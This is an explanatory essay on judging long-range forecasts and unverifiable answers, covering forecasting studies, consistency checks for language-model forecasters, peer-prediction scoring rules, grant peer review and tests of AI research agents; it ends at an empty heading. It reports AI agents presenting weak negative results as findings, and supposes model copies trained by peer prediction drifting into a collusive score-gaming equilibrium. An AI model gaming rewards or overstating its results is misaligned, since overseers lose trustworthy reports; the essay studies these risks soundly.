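Before the outcome of a forecast for 2040 is known, users can check whether the forecaster's probabilities contradict each other and whether the earlier events the forecast implies are happening. Anyone who relies on such a forecast has to act long before 2040. No AI system has a track record over that long a period, because language models have been useful forecasters for only a few years, so the evidence on long-range accuracy comes from human forecasters.

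### How accurate have long-range forecasts been?

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) studied old forecasts on behalf of a grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy and found that he could learn little from them. Many were too vague to judge, such as a 1964 prediction of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Others were precise but hard to check, such as a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have passed a million people by 2000. The two sources that might have settled it had no figures for that year. Forecasters rarely stated probabilities, and there was usually no baseline for comparison. Often nobody seems to have planned to check the forecasts, so forecasters had little reason to try hard.

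*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) avoids most of these problems. Tetlock collected probabilities from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the last of the 25-year questions resolved in 2022. Both groups forecast whether each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast 40 possible changes to national borders. Some forecasters were specialists in the subject and the rest were well-educated generalists. The table compares their average Brier scores (lower is better) with those of a baseline that always forecasts the true base rate, which nobody could have known in advance.

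| Years ahead | Nuclear: base rate | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Borders: base rate | Borders: specialists | Borders: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

All the scores get worse as forecasts reach further ahead, partly because more countries had changed by the later dates, so the edge over the baseline is a fairer measure. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' edge was 0.06 at ten years and 0.05 at 25. On borders, everyone's edge fell from 0.04 to 0.02, and specialists did no better than the others. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a companion piece, reports discrimination scores for the 25-year nuclear forecasts of 0.97 for specialists and 0.89 for generalists. The discrimination score is the chance that a forecaster gave a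 higher probability to a country that went nuclear than to one that didn't.

The nuclear result rests on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, and two of them were on both lists. The specialists' lead looks highly significant (p < 0.001) in a test that treats the forecasts as 126 separate cases, but these are 42 questions asked at three horizons each, so the effective sample is much smaller. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they concede that the study amounts to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

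One more event could have reversed the ranking. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave, on average, a 5% chance that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If someone had, the specialists' average Brier score for their 10-year and 25-year forecasts would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73.

### Does accuracy now show whom to believe about 2100?

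In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked for forecasts about threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI, some as far ahead as 2100. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run. Four months of discussion, with rewards for sharing their best arguments, hardly changed either group's views. The tournament also included short-term questions, which the organisers hoped would help to show whose long-term forecasts to trust.

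By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Both groups had also overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts.

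The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's views on risk by 2100. This is weak evidence that no link exists, because the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, too small a difference in skill to reveal much of a correlation. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The next large batch of answers is due in 2030. One of the questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

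### Do the probabilities fit together?

Some errors can be found before the outcome is known. Suppose a forecaster gives a 7% chance that colds will halve by 2040, a 30% chance that regulators will approve a universal cold vaccine by 2035, and a 40% chance that colds will halve by 2040 if that happens. The last two numbers imply at least a 12% chance of halving, so at least one of the three is wrong, though the contradiction doesn't show which.

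*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) automates ten tests of this kind. For example, the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 100%, and rewording a question must not change the answer. If one event implies another, the first can't be more likely than the second, so a war before 2035 can't be more probable than a war before 2040. For each test, software takes an ordinary forecasting question, writes the related ones, and asks the model each one separately.

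The researchers measure a contradiction by its arbitrage, the profit a trader could be certain of making from it. The model's probabilities serve as the opening prices in a market that pays by the log score. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to r receives ln(r/p) dollars if it happens and ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't.

Suppose a model gives the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance each of winning an election that one of them must win. The trader moves both prices to 50%. If the Democrats win, the trader loses 18.2 cents on their price, since ln(0.5/0.6) = −0.182, and gains 22.3 cents on the Republicans' price, since ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.223. If the Republicans win, the two amounts swap. Either way the trader makes 4.1 cents. For any event and its negation with forecasts a and b, the guaranteed profit is

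−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)),

which is zero when a + b = 1.

This measure scores all ten tests in the same unit and penalises contradictions more when they are near 0% or 100%. Forecasts of 50% for an event and 60% for its negation miss the required total of 100% by ten points and give a profit of 0.010, the limit Paleka and colleagues set for failing a test. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss by ten points but give a profit of 0.057.

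The researchers tested versions of eight language models on questions that had resolved in the summer of 2024, to compare consistency with accuracy. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, failed the negation test on more than half of the pairs. Models with fewer contradictions tended to have better Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.62 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 on questions that software had written from news articles. The test that tracked accuracy most closely checked whether the chance of A, times the chance of B given A, equals the chance of both. Its correlations on the two sets were 0.92 and 0.71, while those of the negation test were 0.60 and −0.36.

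These figures are all uncertain because they come from only eight models, and the best result from ten tests is partly due to luck. Models that do well on one task also tend to do well on others. Error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated at 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, so much of what the consistency tests measure may be general ability.

Making a forecaster more consistent does not necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a system that asked GPT-4o-mini related questions and adjusted its answers until a trader could no longer profit from them. The adjusted answers were more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but they did not reliably become more consistent on other rules or more accurate. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the negation and rewording tests. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained to be consistent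 might learn to pass the tests without learning anything about the world.

They have also published 3,000 tests built from questions that resolve by 2028. Researchers can measure a model's consistency on these now and, once the questions resolve, check whether consistency is still linked to accuracy for questions several years away. It may not be, since the evidence so far comes from questions that resolved within a few months.

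Forecasts for different periods should also be consistent with each other. If an event has the same independent risk f every year, the chance that it happens within T years is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ. A 1% yearly risk of nuclear war, for example, means a 63% risk over a century. Tetlock and colleagues found that most people raised their forecasts too little as the period lengthened, and that the nuclear specialists' forecasts came closest to the formula. The specialists' average forecasts of nuclear war for 10, 25, 50 and 100 years were 5%, 11%, 29% and 40%. A constant yearly risk that gives 5% over ten years would give 12%, 23% and 40% for the longer periods.

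The other forecasters' average started at 13% and reached only 42% after a century, when the formula gives 75%. But an average can fall short of the formula even if every forecaster follows it. If half of them had started at 0% and the other half at 26%, and all had followed the formula, their average for the century would have been 48%. The formula also doesn't apply to someone who expects the risk to fall, perhaps because of disarmament. The only strict rule is that the total probability can't go down as the period gets longer.

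### Are the nearer predictions coming true?

A long-range forecast usually implies shorter-range ones. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, contains many with dates. In it, AI systems take over coding early in 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year.

In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025. They scored each numerical prediction by pace, where 100% means reality kept up with the scenario and 50% means it moved half as fast. They estimated overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace and judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on schedule.

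The individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. The coding time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that an AI system can complete 80% of the time. It grew at 104% of the pace in the forecasters' own model but at 66% of the pace in their published graph, which contained an error.

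The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category to keep these from dominating. Averaging the predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculate that at a pace of 65%, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 if growth in computing power and staff slows as they expect. The same calculation at a pace of 84% gives roughly mid-2027 to mid-2028, before any slowdown.

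A forecast can also get a bad grade because its starting estimate was wrong. The scenario's figures for how much AI speeds up AI research got one of the lowest grades, 17%. The forecasters told readers of the grading that they had overestimated the speed-up in early 2025 because the research organisation METR had not yet published a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. A commenter on the blog Second Thoughts, apparently one of the graders, attributes most of the low grade to this correction rather than to slow progress since then.

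A few wrong details don't refute the scenario, because its writers never thought all of it was likely to happen. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that they wanted it to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and that vaguer claims are more likely to be true. The grading is more useful for revising a forecast date. The scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By early 2026, his median for fully automated coding was 2029, and Lifland's was the early 2030s.

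How much a missed prediction should lower someone's confidence in a long-range forecast depends on how much more likely they thought a miss would be if the forecast was wrong. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will automate coding by 2028. They think a benchmark score has a 60% chance of passing some level this year if that is going to happen, and a 20% chance if it isn't. If the score falls short, their 30% should drop to about 18%. If they had expected a 60% chance in both cases, it should stay at 30%.

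Many disagreements about AI are of this second kind. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that people who expect advanced AI to come late don't necessarily expect slow progress on benchmarks. They may think benchmarks are weak evidence of the abilities that matter. Epoch AI identifies this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize. More benchmark results would not settle it. Lifland and Kokotajlo doubt that anyone will know with high confidence by the end of 2026 whether the takeoff will begin in 2027.

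### When a short-term measure stands in for a long-term one

Benchmark scores are proxies, early measures used in place of an outcome that won't be known until later. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out strict conditions for using a proxy to judge a medical treatment. Roughly, the proxy has to predict the outcome, and the treatment has to affect the outcome only through the proxy.

A proxy can predict an outcome well until someone acts on it, and the standard example comes from heart drugs. Heart-attack survivors with many irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. In a large trial comparing the drugs with a placebo, more than twice as many patients died on the drugs. The project against colds could make a similar mistake if it judged an AI adviser by how many cold vaccines reached clinical trials. The adviser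 could raise that number by recommending grants for weak vaccines, without making colds any rarer by 2040.

A proxy can also mislead when nobody acts on it, if it comes from an unrepresentative case. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's account of a well-known forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra of when transformative AI would arrive. Cotra had to estimate how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing that AI requires. She used a rate of 30% a year, and her main source had measured progress on matching AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. The rate at the frontier of AI turned out to be about 200%, which over five years gives a 243-fold improvement instead of a 3.7-fold one.

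Cotra had said she was least sure of this number. Her forecasts of AI spending and computing prices were close, so someone who checked only those two a few years later would have concluded that her overall forecast was on course.

A forecaster whose probabilities contradict one another has made at least one mistake, whatever happens in 2040. Consistent probabilities and accurate early predictions prove much less. Suppose one forecaster gives a 7% chance that colds will be half as common by 2040, and another gives 40%. Both are consistent and expect the same vaccine trials by 2030 and the same approval by 2035, but they disagree about how many people will get vaccinated against a cold. Even if every trial and approval arrived on time, a funder would have no more reason to believe 7% than 40%.

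## Can answers be scored when no outcome will ever arrive?

Nobody will ever know how many Americans would have survived 2020 if the government had ordered everyone to wear masks that August. Unlike a forecast for 2040, an answer to this question can't be checked by waiting, because the government never gave the order. Economists have designed several ways to score such answers by comparing them with other people's. The most obvious way, paying people when their answers match, can give them a reason to lie.

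### Peer prediction

Suppose a funder of research on colds hires reviewers to read grant applications. Half the applications are strong and half are weak, but nobody will ever find out which are which. Reviewers like a strong application 85% of the time and a weak one 45% of the time. A reviewer who dislikes an application will conclude that it is probably weak, but there is still a 54% chance that a second reviewer liked it. If the funder pays reviewers for agreeing with each other, the first reviewer is more likely to be paid for calling the application promising than for calling it weak.

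Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, use the same probabilities in an example about product ratings. They solve the problem by treating each rating as a forecast of the other. If a reviewer says "promising", the funder calculates a 71% chance that the other reviewer will also say "promising". If the reviewer says "unpromising", that chance is 54%. Once the other rating arrives, the reviewer receives the log score of the forecast. The table shows the average score if the other reviewer is honest (closer to zero is better).

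| The reviewer's real opinion | Says "promising" | Says "unpromising" |
|---|---|---|
| Promising | −0.60 | −0.66 |
| Unpromising | −0.75 | −0.69 |

Honesty scores better in both rows. It is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. The log score rewards people for reporting the probability they believe, and the funder has worked out that probability for them.

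There are other equilibria, however. If the second reviewer calls everything promising, the first gets −0.34 for doing the same and −0.62 for saying "unpromising". Neither has a reason to change, and both score higher than honest reviewers, who average −0.63. Calling everything unpromising is also an equilibrium, but reviewers then score only −0.78.

With at least three reviewers, the funder can charge each one an amount equal to another reviewer's score, as long as their own rating doesn't affect that score. The payments then add up to zero, so the reviewers can't gain as a group by calling every application promising. But they don't lose by it either, and it saves them from reading the applications. Miller and colleagues also suggest choosing the comparison reviewer at random after the ratings are in, and asking an outside expert to check suspicious patterns.

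Even if the other reviewers are honest, the reward for reading is small. In this example, a reviewer who reads the application averages 0.024 points more than one who says "promising" without opening it. If reading takes $50 worth of time, each point has to be worth at least $2,100 to make up for it. The payment to a reviewer who says "promising" would then vary by $1,900 depending on one other person's opinion.

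The method also assumes that the funder knows how often strong and weak applications impress reviewers, perhaps from past ratings, and that reviewers know nothing else about what the others will say. The second assumption fails for an employee who knows the boss's tastes and can predict the boss's rating better than the scoring system can. Miller and colleagues cite a proof by the economist Canice Prendergast that, in this case, no score can fully separate the employee's own opinion from what the employee expects the boss to think.

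### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Dražen Prelec, a psychologist and economist at MIT, published a method that works even if the organiser doesn't know these probabilities. According to MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum*, respondents answer the question and also predict how others will answer it. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted.

Suppose many reviewers rate a weak application and 55% call it unpromising. Those reviewers predict that 46% of all reviewers will call it unpromising, while the rest predict 29%. Prelec's formula takes a geometric mean of the predictions, about 37%. "Unpromising" is therefore surprisingly common, and each reviewer who chose it scores ln(0.55/0.37), or about 0.4. "Promising" is less common than predicted and scores about −0.3. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

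Honest answers have higher expected scores because people take their own opinion as evidence about what others think. A reviewer who dislikes an application expects more dislike than the other reviewers do, and so expects "unpromising" to be more common than predicted. In this example, that reviewer's expected score is 0.15 for answering honestly and −0.19 for pretending to like the application. If everyone agreed to say "promising" and predicted that everyone would, the answer would be exactly as common as predicted and would score zero.

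Prelec and two colleagues later used a similar rule to pick the best answer to a question, which can mean overruling the majority. If 60% of experts say a strategy will work, but the experts predicted on average that 75% would say so, the rule picks "it won't work". This makes sense if the dissenters know the popular argument and also know what is wrong with it.

The method assumes that there are many respondents, that they have the same expectations before seeing any evidence, and that people who give the same answer make the same predictions. Real groups often don't meet these conditions. Suppose that 6% of the public believe in a worthless cold cure, but people predict on average that 3% do. The belief is then surprisingly common, so the believers score very well. Frank and colleagues found in 2017 that the method made people more honest in online surveys, but people can honestly report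 false beliefs.

### Predicting another group of experts

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) divides forecasters with strong records into two groups that can't communicate. Each forecaster earns more the closer their forecasts are to the other group's median. Forecasters who expect the other group to work hard and get close to the truth should do the same.

This method can also have bad equilibria. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie have to forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if their forecasts match. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, none of them would gain by changing only their own answer. But if everyone knows that Anna always does the careful work, Bob and Charlie have to do it too to match her forecast.

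A forecaster may also ignore useful evidence that the other team is unlikely to have found, so Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%.

Researchers tested the method on questions that did resolve. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities, such as the oil price and New York's temperature, for the end of the month. One group could win $100 prizes for accuracy, another for coming close to a panel of superforecasters, and a third by lottery. The typical error was almost the same in the first two groups (−0.53 and −0.52 on a standardised scale where lower is better) and larger in the lottery group (−0.34). On a second measure, which scored the whole range of each forecast, the group rewarded for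 matching the superforecasters did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy (p = 0.03).

This experiment shows that ordinary people make good forecasts when they try to match those of a good panel. But the organisers scored the superforecasters on that panel against real outcomes, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when two groups are scored only against each other.

In the second study, two teams of about a dozen top forecasters estimated in the summer of 2020 how many Americans would die of COVID that year under each of 13 policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. They thought a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would prevent the most deaths, over 40,000. Some of the agreement was inevitable, because a ban on gatherings of more than ten people has to prevent at least as many infections as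 a ban on those of more than 50.

The teams didn't talk to each other, but they could draw on the same epidemiological models and news stories. Their combined median forecast for the year, assuming no new policy, was 280,000 deaths, and almost 379,000 people died. They had typically given a 25% chance to more than 333,000 deaths, so this doesn't prove that they forecast badly. But if both teams made the same underestimate, neither would lose money for it.

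Later research on the pandemic supports some of the teams' rankings, such as the low value they gave to contact tracing. It finds weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had ranked as the best single policy, though their version was stricter than most real ones. In an anonymous survey after the tournament, seven of 19 forecasters said they had not always reported their exact beliefs. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes using the method for risks to humanity's survival, where there would be even less later research to compare the answers with.

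### Markets that settle on the last forecast

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, replace the outcome with the forecast of someone who knows more. Participants give their probabilities one at a time, and each sees the earlier ones. After every forecast there is some chance that the market closes. The organiser then scores nearly all the participants against the final forecast. If it is q, someone who said p receives

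q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p),

which is the average log score they would get if the event happened with probability q.

The random ending matters because there is no later participant to score the last one against. If participants knew who would be last, they couldn't count on that person being honest, so the second-to-last would have less reason to be honest, and so on back to the first.

Suppose a participant believes there is a 60% chance that a mask order would have saved at least 10,000 lives. One more person will then forecast, using independent evidence that points the right way 80% of the time. If the participant honestly reports 60%, the final forecast will be 86% or 27%, depending on that evidence, and the participant expects it to average 60%. Scoring the participant against the final forecast is therefore like scoring them against an outcome with a 60% chance, so 60% looks like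 the best report.

But a participant can influence the final forecast. If this participant says 90% and the next person believes it, the final forecast will be 97% or 69%, and exaggerating raises the participant's expected score from −0.67 to −0.44. If twenty people follow, each with independent evidence of the same quality, the final forecast will be close to 0% or 100% whatever the participant says, and exaggerating lowers the expected score to −0.98. This is a good reason not to score the last few participants against the final forecast.

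Srinivasan and colleagues show that it is an equilibrium for everyone to be honest and to believe that the others are honest. The result depends on later participants knowing more than earlier ones. If later participants only repeat what they have read, the final forecast contains no new evidence.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls "self-resolving prediction market" a misnomer, because participants deal only with the organiser and the method is peer prediction in sequence. If people traded with one another and the organiser settled their contracts at the final price, the contracts would be worth only what the next buyer would pay. The survey describes one real market that settled this way, in which traders predicted whether scientific findings would replicate. They were right about 75% of the findings, but the replications took so long that the researchers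 settled on the final prices. The traders had expected to be paid according to the real results, so this isn't evidence that such a market works.

### When the peers are AI models

All these methods need peers whose mistakes are at least partly unrelated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three language models from different companies (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Each model's error on a question was its forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 without the 154 questions whose answers the models seemed to have learned in training. By the formula for effective sample size, three forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones.

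Spiro contrasts the 0.77 correlation between models' errors with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but the human figures come from earlier research on different questions. Much of the 0.77 is also unavoidable, because every model's error is measured against the same outcome. If two forecasters each missed the true probability by ten points in unrelated directions, on questions where chance alone produces a Brier score of 0.16, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.94.

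The Metaculus community's forecasts help separate chance from shared mistakes. They had a Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions, compared with 0.16 to 0.18 for the models, so chance can explain at most about 0.084 points of each model's score. Subtracting that amount leaves a correlation of about 0.5 between the models' avoidable mistakes, or more if the community's forecasts were far from perfect. Three models with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. All three also gave "yes" too high a probability on average, by 7 to 14 percentage points.

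Some of the overlap may come from missing the same news, since the models received only each question's title and background. Newer systems that search the web may overlap less. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, small teams of bots beat the best single bot, so the bots can't all have made the same mistakes, even though nearly all the leading developers surveyed had used the same model.

Adding people to the panel may not supply independent errors either. Spiro found that the models' average errors on five topics, such as technology and health, closely resembled the human community's errors before ChatGPT's release (a correlation of 0.87). He suggests that the models learned human biases from their training data. This is weak evidence because it covers only five topics, and the resemblance disappeared on later questions.

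Agreement between copies of a single model is weaker evidence that their answers are right. If fifty people search independently and each has a 10% chance of finding an article, at least one will almost certainly find it. Fifty copies that run the same searches have a 90% chance of all missing it. Two teams of these copies could therefore produce nearly identical rankings of COVID policies even if the rankings were wrong.

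Using these scores as a training reward could make the problem worse. Suppose a developer trains two copies of a model to review grant applications and rewards them by peer prediction. Honest reviews score −0.63 on average, while calling every application promising scores −0.34. Training favors the highest-scoring behavior, and because both copies change together, they could move to the higher-scoring equilibrium without any explicit agreement. Scoring the model against a fixed panel of other reviewers would prevent this, but the model could still learn to imitate the panel's biases.

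A high score from any of these methods shows that someone agrees with informed peers, or can predict them. Agreement is weaker evidence of being right when the peers tend to make the same errors. Suppose three advisers are each right 70% of the time about which of two strategies is better, and all three recommend the same one. If their errors are independent, there is a 93% chance they are right. If there is an even chance that all three are repeating a single judgment, and they otherwise judge independently, their errors have a correlation of 0.5 and the chance falls to 76%. If they always agree, it is 70%, the same as for one adviser.

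An evaluator can estimate which case applies by giving the advisers similar questions that do resolve and counting how often they make the same mistakes. That rate may be different for questions that never resolve. Two models forecasting next month's oil price can find different evidence, but when asked whether to fight colds or malaria, they may have little to rely on except the same books and articles from their training.

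## How good are people and AI systems at choosing research directions and strategies?

Later events will rarely show whether philanthropists were right to fight colds rather than malaria, because the results may take decades and have many causes, and nobody can see what the other project would have achieved. The project's backers may also change its goal, for example by calling it a success if it fails to halve colds but leads to a good asthma drug.

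Science funders make thousands of these choices a year, and researchers have tried to measure how good those choices are. Much of the evidence comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Panels of scientists score the grant applications, and the agency ranks them by percentile, where 0 is best. It generally funds them in that order until the money runs out.

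### Do review scores predict results?

In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha published a study of how well peer reviewers' scores predict the results of NIH grants. Their sample of 137,215 grants from 1980 to 2008 is by far the largest in any study of this question, according to the blog Nintil. They counted the papers each grant produced within five years, the citations those papers had received by 2013, and the patents that drew on them. Among grants from the same field and year whose applicants had similar careers, a score ten percentile points worse predicted 7% fewer papers, 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents. The reviewers therefore seem to have learned something from the proposals that the applicants' CVs didn't show.

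Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed these data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. The NIH seldom funds applications outside the best 20%, so they kept only the 102,740 grants in that range. Among these grants, the percentile score explained about 1% of the variation in citations. Its discrimination score was 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. The nuclear specialists in Tetlock's study reached 0.97. Of the grants with a perfect percentile score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

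The two findings are compatible. By Fang and colleagues' figures, a score ten points better predicts about 96 more citations, which is a lot when the typical grant receives 128. But grants with the same score typically vary by about 600 citations, because a few receive thousands. An agency that makes thousands of grants should therefore use the scores, since a small advantage adds up, as a forecaster's small edge does over many forecasts. A single project's score is almost no help in judging whether that project was a good choice.

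Some of the link between review scores and citations may come from timing rather than the reviewers' judgment. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while competition for grants grew, so later grants tended to have both better scores and more citations. Li and Agha compared grants within the same year and still found the link.

Both analyses cover only funded applications, so neither can show whether the NIH turned down better projects. This is the selective labels problem again. Adding the rejected applicants wouldn't solve it, because a grant helps a scientist publish whatever the quality of the idea. Researchers can separate the effect of the money from the quality of the idea by comparing applicants just above and just below the funding line. Suppose the line is at the 10th percentile, and applicants at the 10th go on to publish seven papers while those at the 11th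 publish six. Their proposals were almost equally good, so the extra paper probably came from the money. But this comparison can't show whether reviewers rank proposals well, because it uses only proposals that they could hardly tell apart.

Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers identify the best 20% of applications and that the agency then choose among these at random or by its own priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council had already adopted a lottery for one of its programmes. A lottery would lose whatever predictive value the scores have, which seems to matter most at the top, where grants with scores of 2 or better earned significantly more citations than the rest. But it would also give the agency the records it needs to evaluate other advisers by inverse propensity weighting.

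### What citations miss

Citations mostly measure attention. A paper with 100 citations may be ordinary in one field and exceptional in another, and established scientists attract citations partly because they are established. A project that shows an approach doesn't work may save other teams years of work but earn few citations. Li and Agha wanted to link grants to patients' health and survival, but this was too difficult.

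Papers can also attract attention very late. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on inheritance in peas in 1866, and scientists largely ignored them until 1900, when three botanists arrived at similar results. Specialists in citation data call such papers sleeping beauties. Li and Agha stopped counting citations in 2013, so grants awarded in 2008 had only five years to produce cited papers. By the same rule, a grant for Mendel's experiments would have counted as a failure. It is hard to say how much important work is overlooked this way, because we know only about the papers that somebody eventually noticed.

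### Do reviewers agree with each other?

Funders can check whether reviewers agree before any research results come in. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) replicated the NIH's review procedure with 43 reviewers and 25 applications and found no agreement about quality. An application's result seemed to depend more on its reviewers than on the research it proposed.

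Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, asked 412 scientists to review three proposals each, from a set of 48. They estimated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects consistent differences between proposals. The average of three reviewers, the usual number at the NIH, had a reliability of 0.2, and it would take 12 reviewers to reach 0.5. If one reviewer's score has reliability r, the average of n reviewers has

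nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Forscher and colleagues' figures imply an r of about 0.08, so it would take about 36 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.75, which is commonly considered good.

These studies may make reviewers look worse than they are, because every proposal in them eventually won funding. In *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee estimated a single reviewer's reliability at about 0.4 for 72 applications of all qualities. Their estimates for small groups of only the best applications were low and sometimes zero. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) found average reliabilities of 0.50 to 0.65 in 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders. Reviewers can therefore tell poor proposals from good ones, but they struggle to rank the good ones, which a funder with little money needs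 them to do.

Discussion makes reviewers agree more without necessarily making them more accurate. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) measured agreement on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement among reviewers was 0.08 before they met and 0.67 within each panel afterwards. Between panels that had discussed the same applications, it was −0.05, so the panels had not reached the same consensus.

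Disagreement among reviewers doesn't explain most of the failure to predict citations. If the panels' scores had a reliability of 0.2, averaging the opinions of an unlimited number of reviewers would multiply the share of variation in citations that the scores explain by five, from 0.8% to about 4%. The rest would still depend on things that reviewers miss or that nobody could have known. An AI reviewer that always gave an application the same score would be perfectly reliable but would face the same uncertainty.

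### AI agents with an open research question

Developers sometimes test AI systems that do research by submitting the systems' papers to conferences, but conference reviewers are unreliable. In both 2014 and 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review some of the same submissions, and the results implied that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the ones that were accepted.

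In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions of two unpublished papers, gave each to an AI agent, and had original authors grade the results. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect that a model for tables of data is facing unfamiliar data. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing power for experiments.

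The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their early hypotheses resembled the original authors'. But the authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had tested their most ambitious ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, abandoned them within ten hours, and presented the weak negative results as findings. One reviewer objected that a few failed attempts could not show that no method would work.

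The agents were therefore better at thinking of directions than at deciding when to give one up. They also responded to criticism from an AI reviewer by adding caveats instead of changing the research. The reviewer saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and raised many of the problems that the human experts later did. This suggests that the same model may judge research better than it conducts it, but Kirgis and colleagues can't confirm this because both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive.

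Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better.

### AI agents with a measurable target

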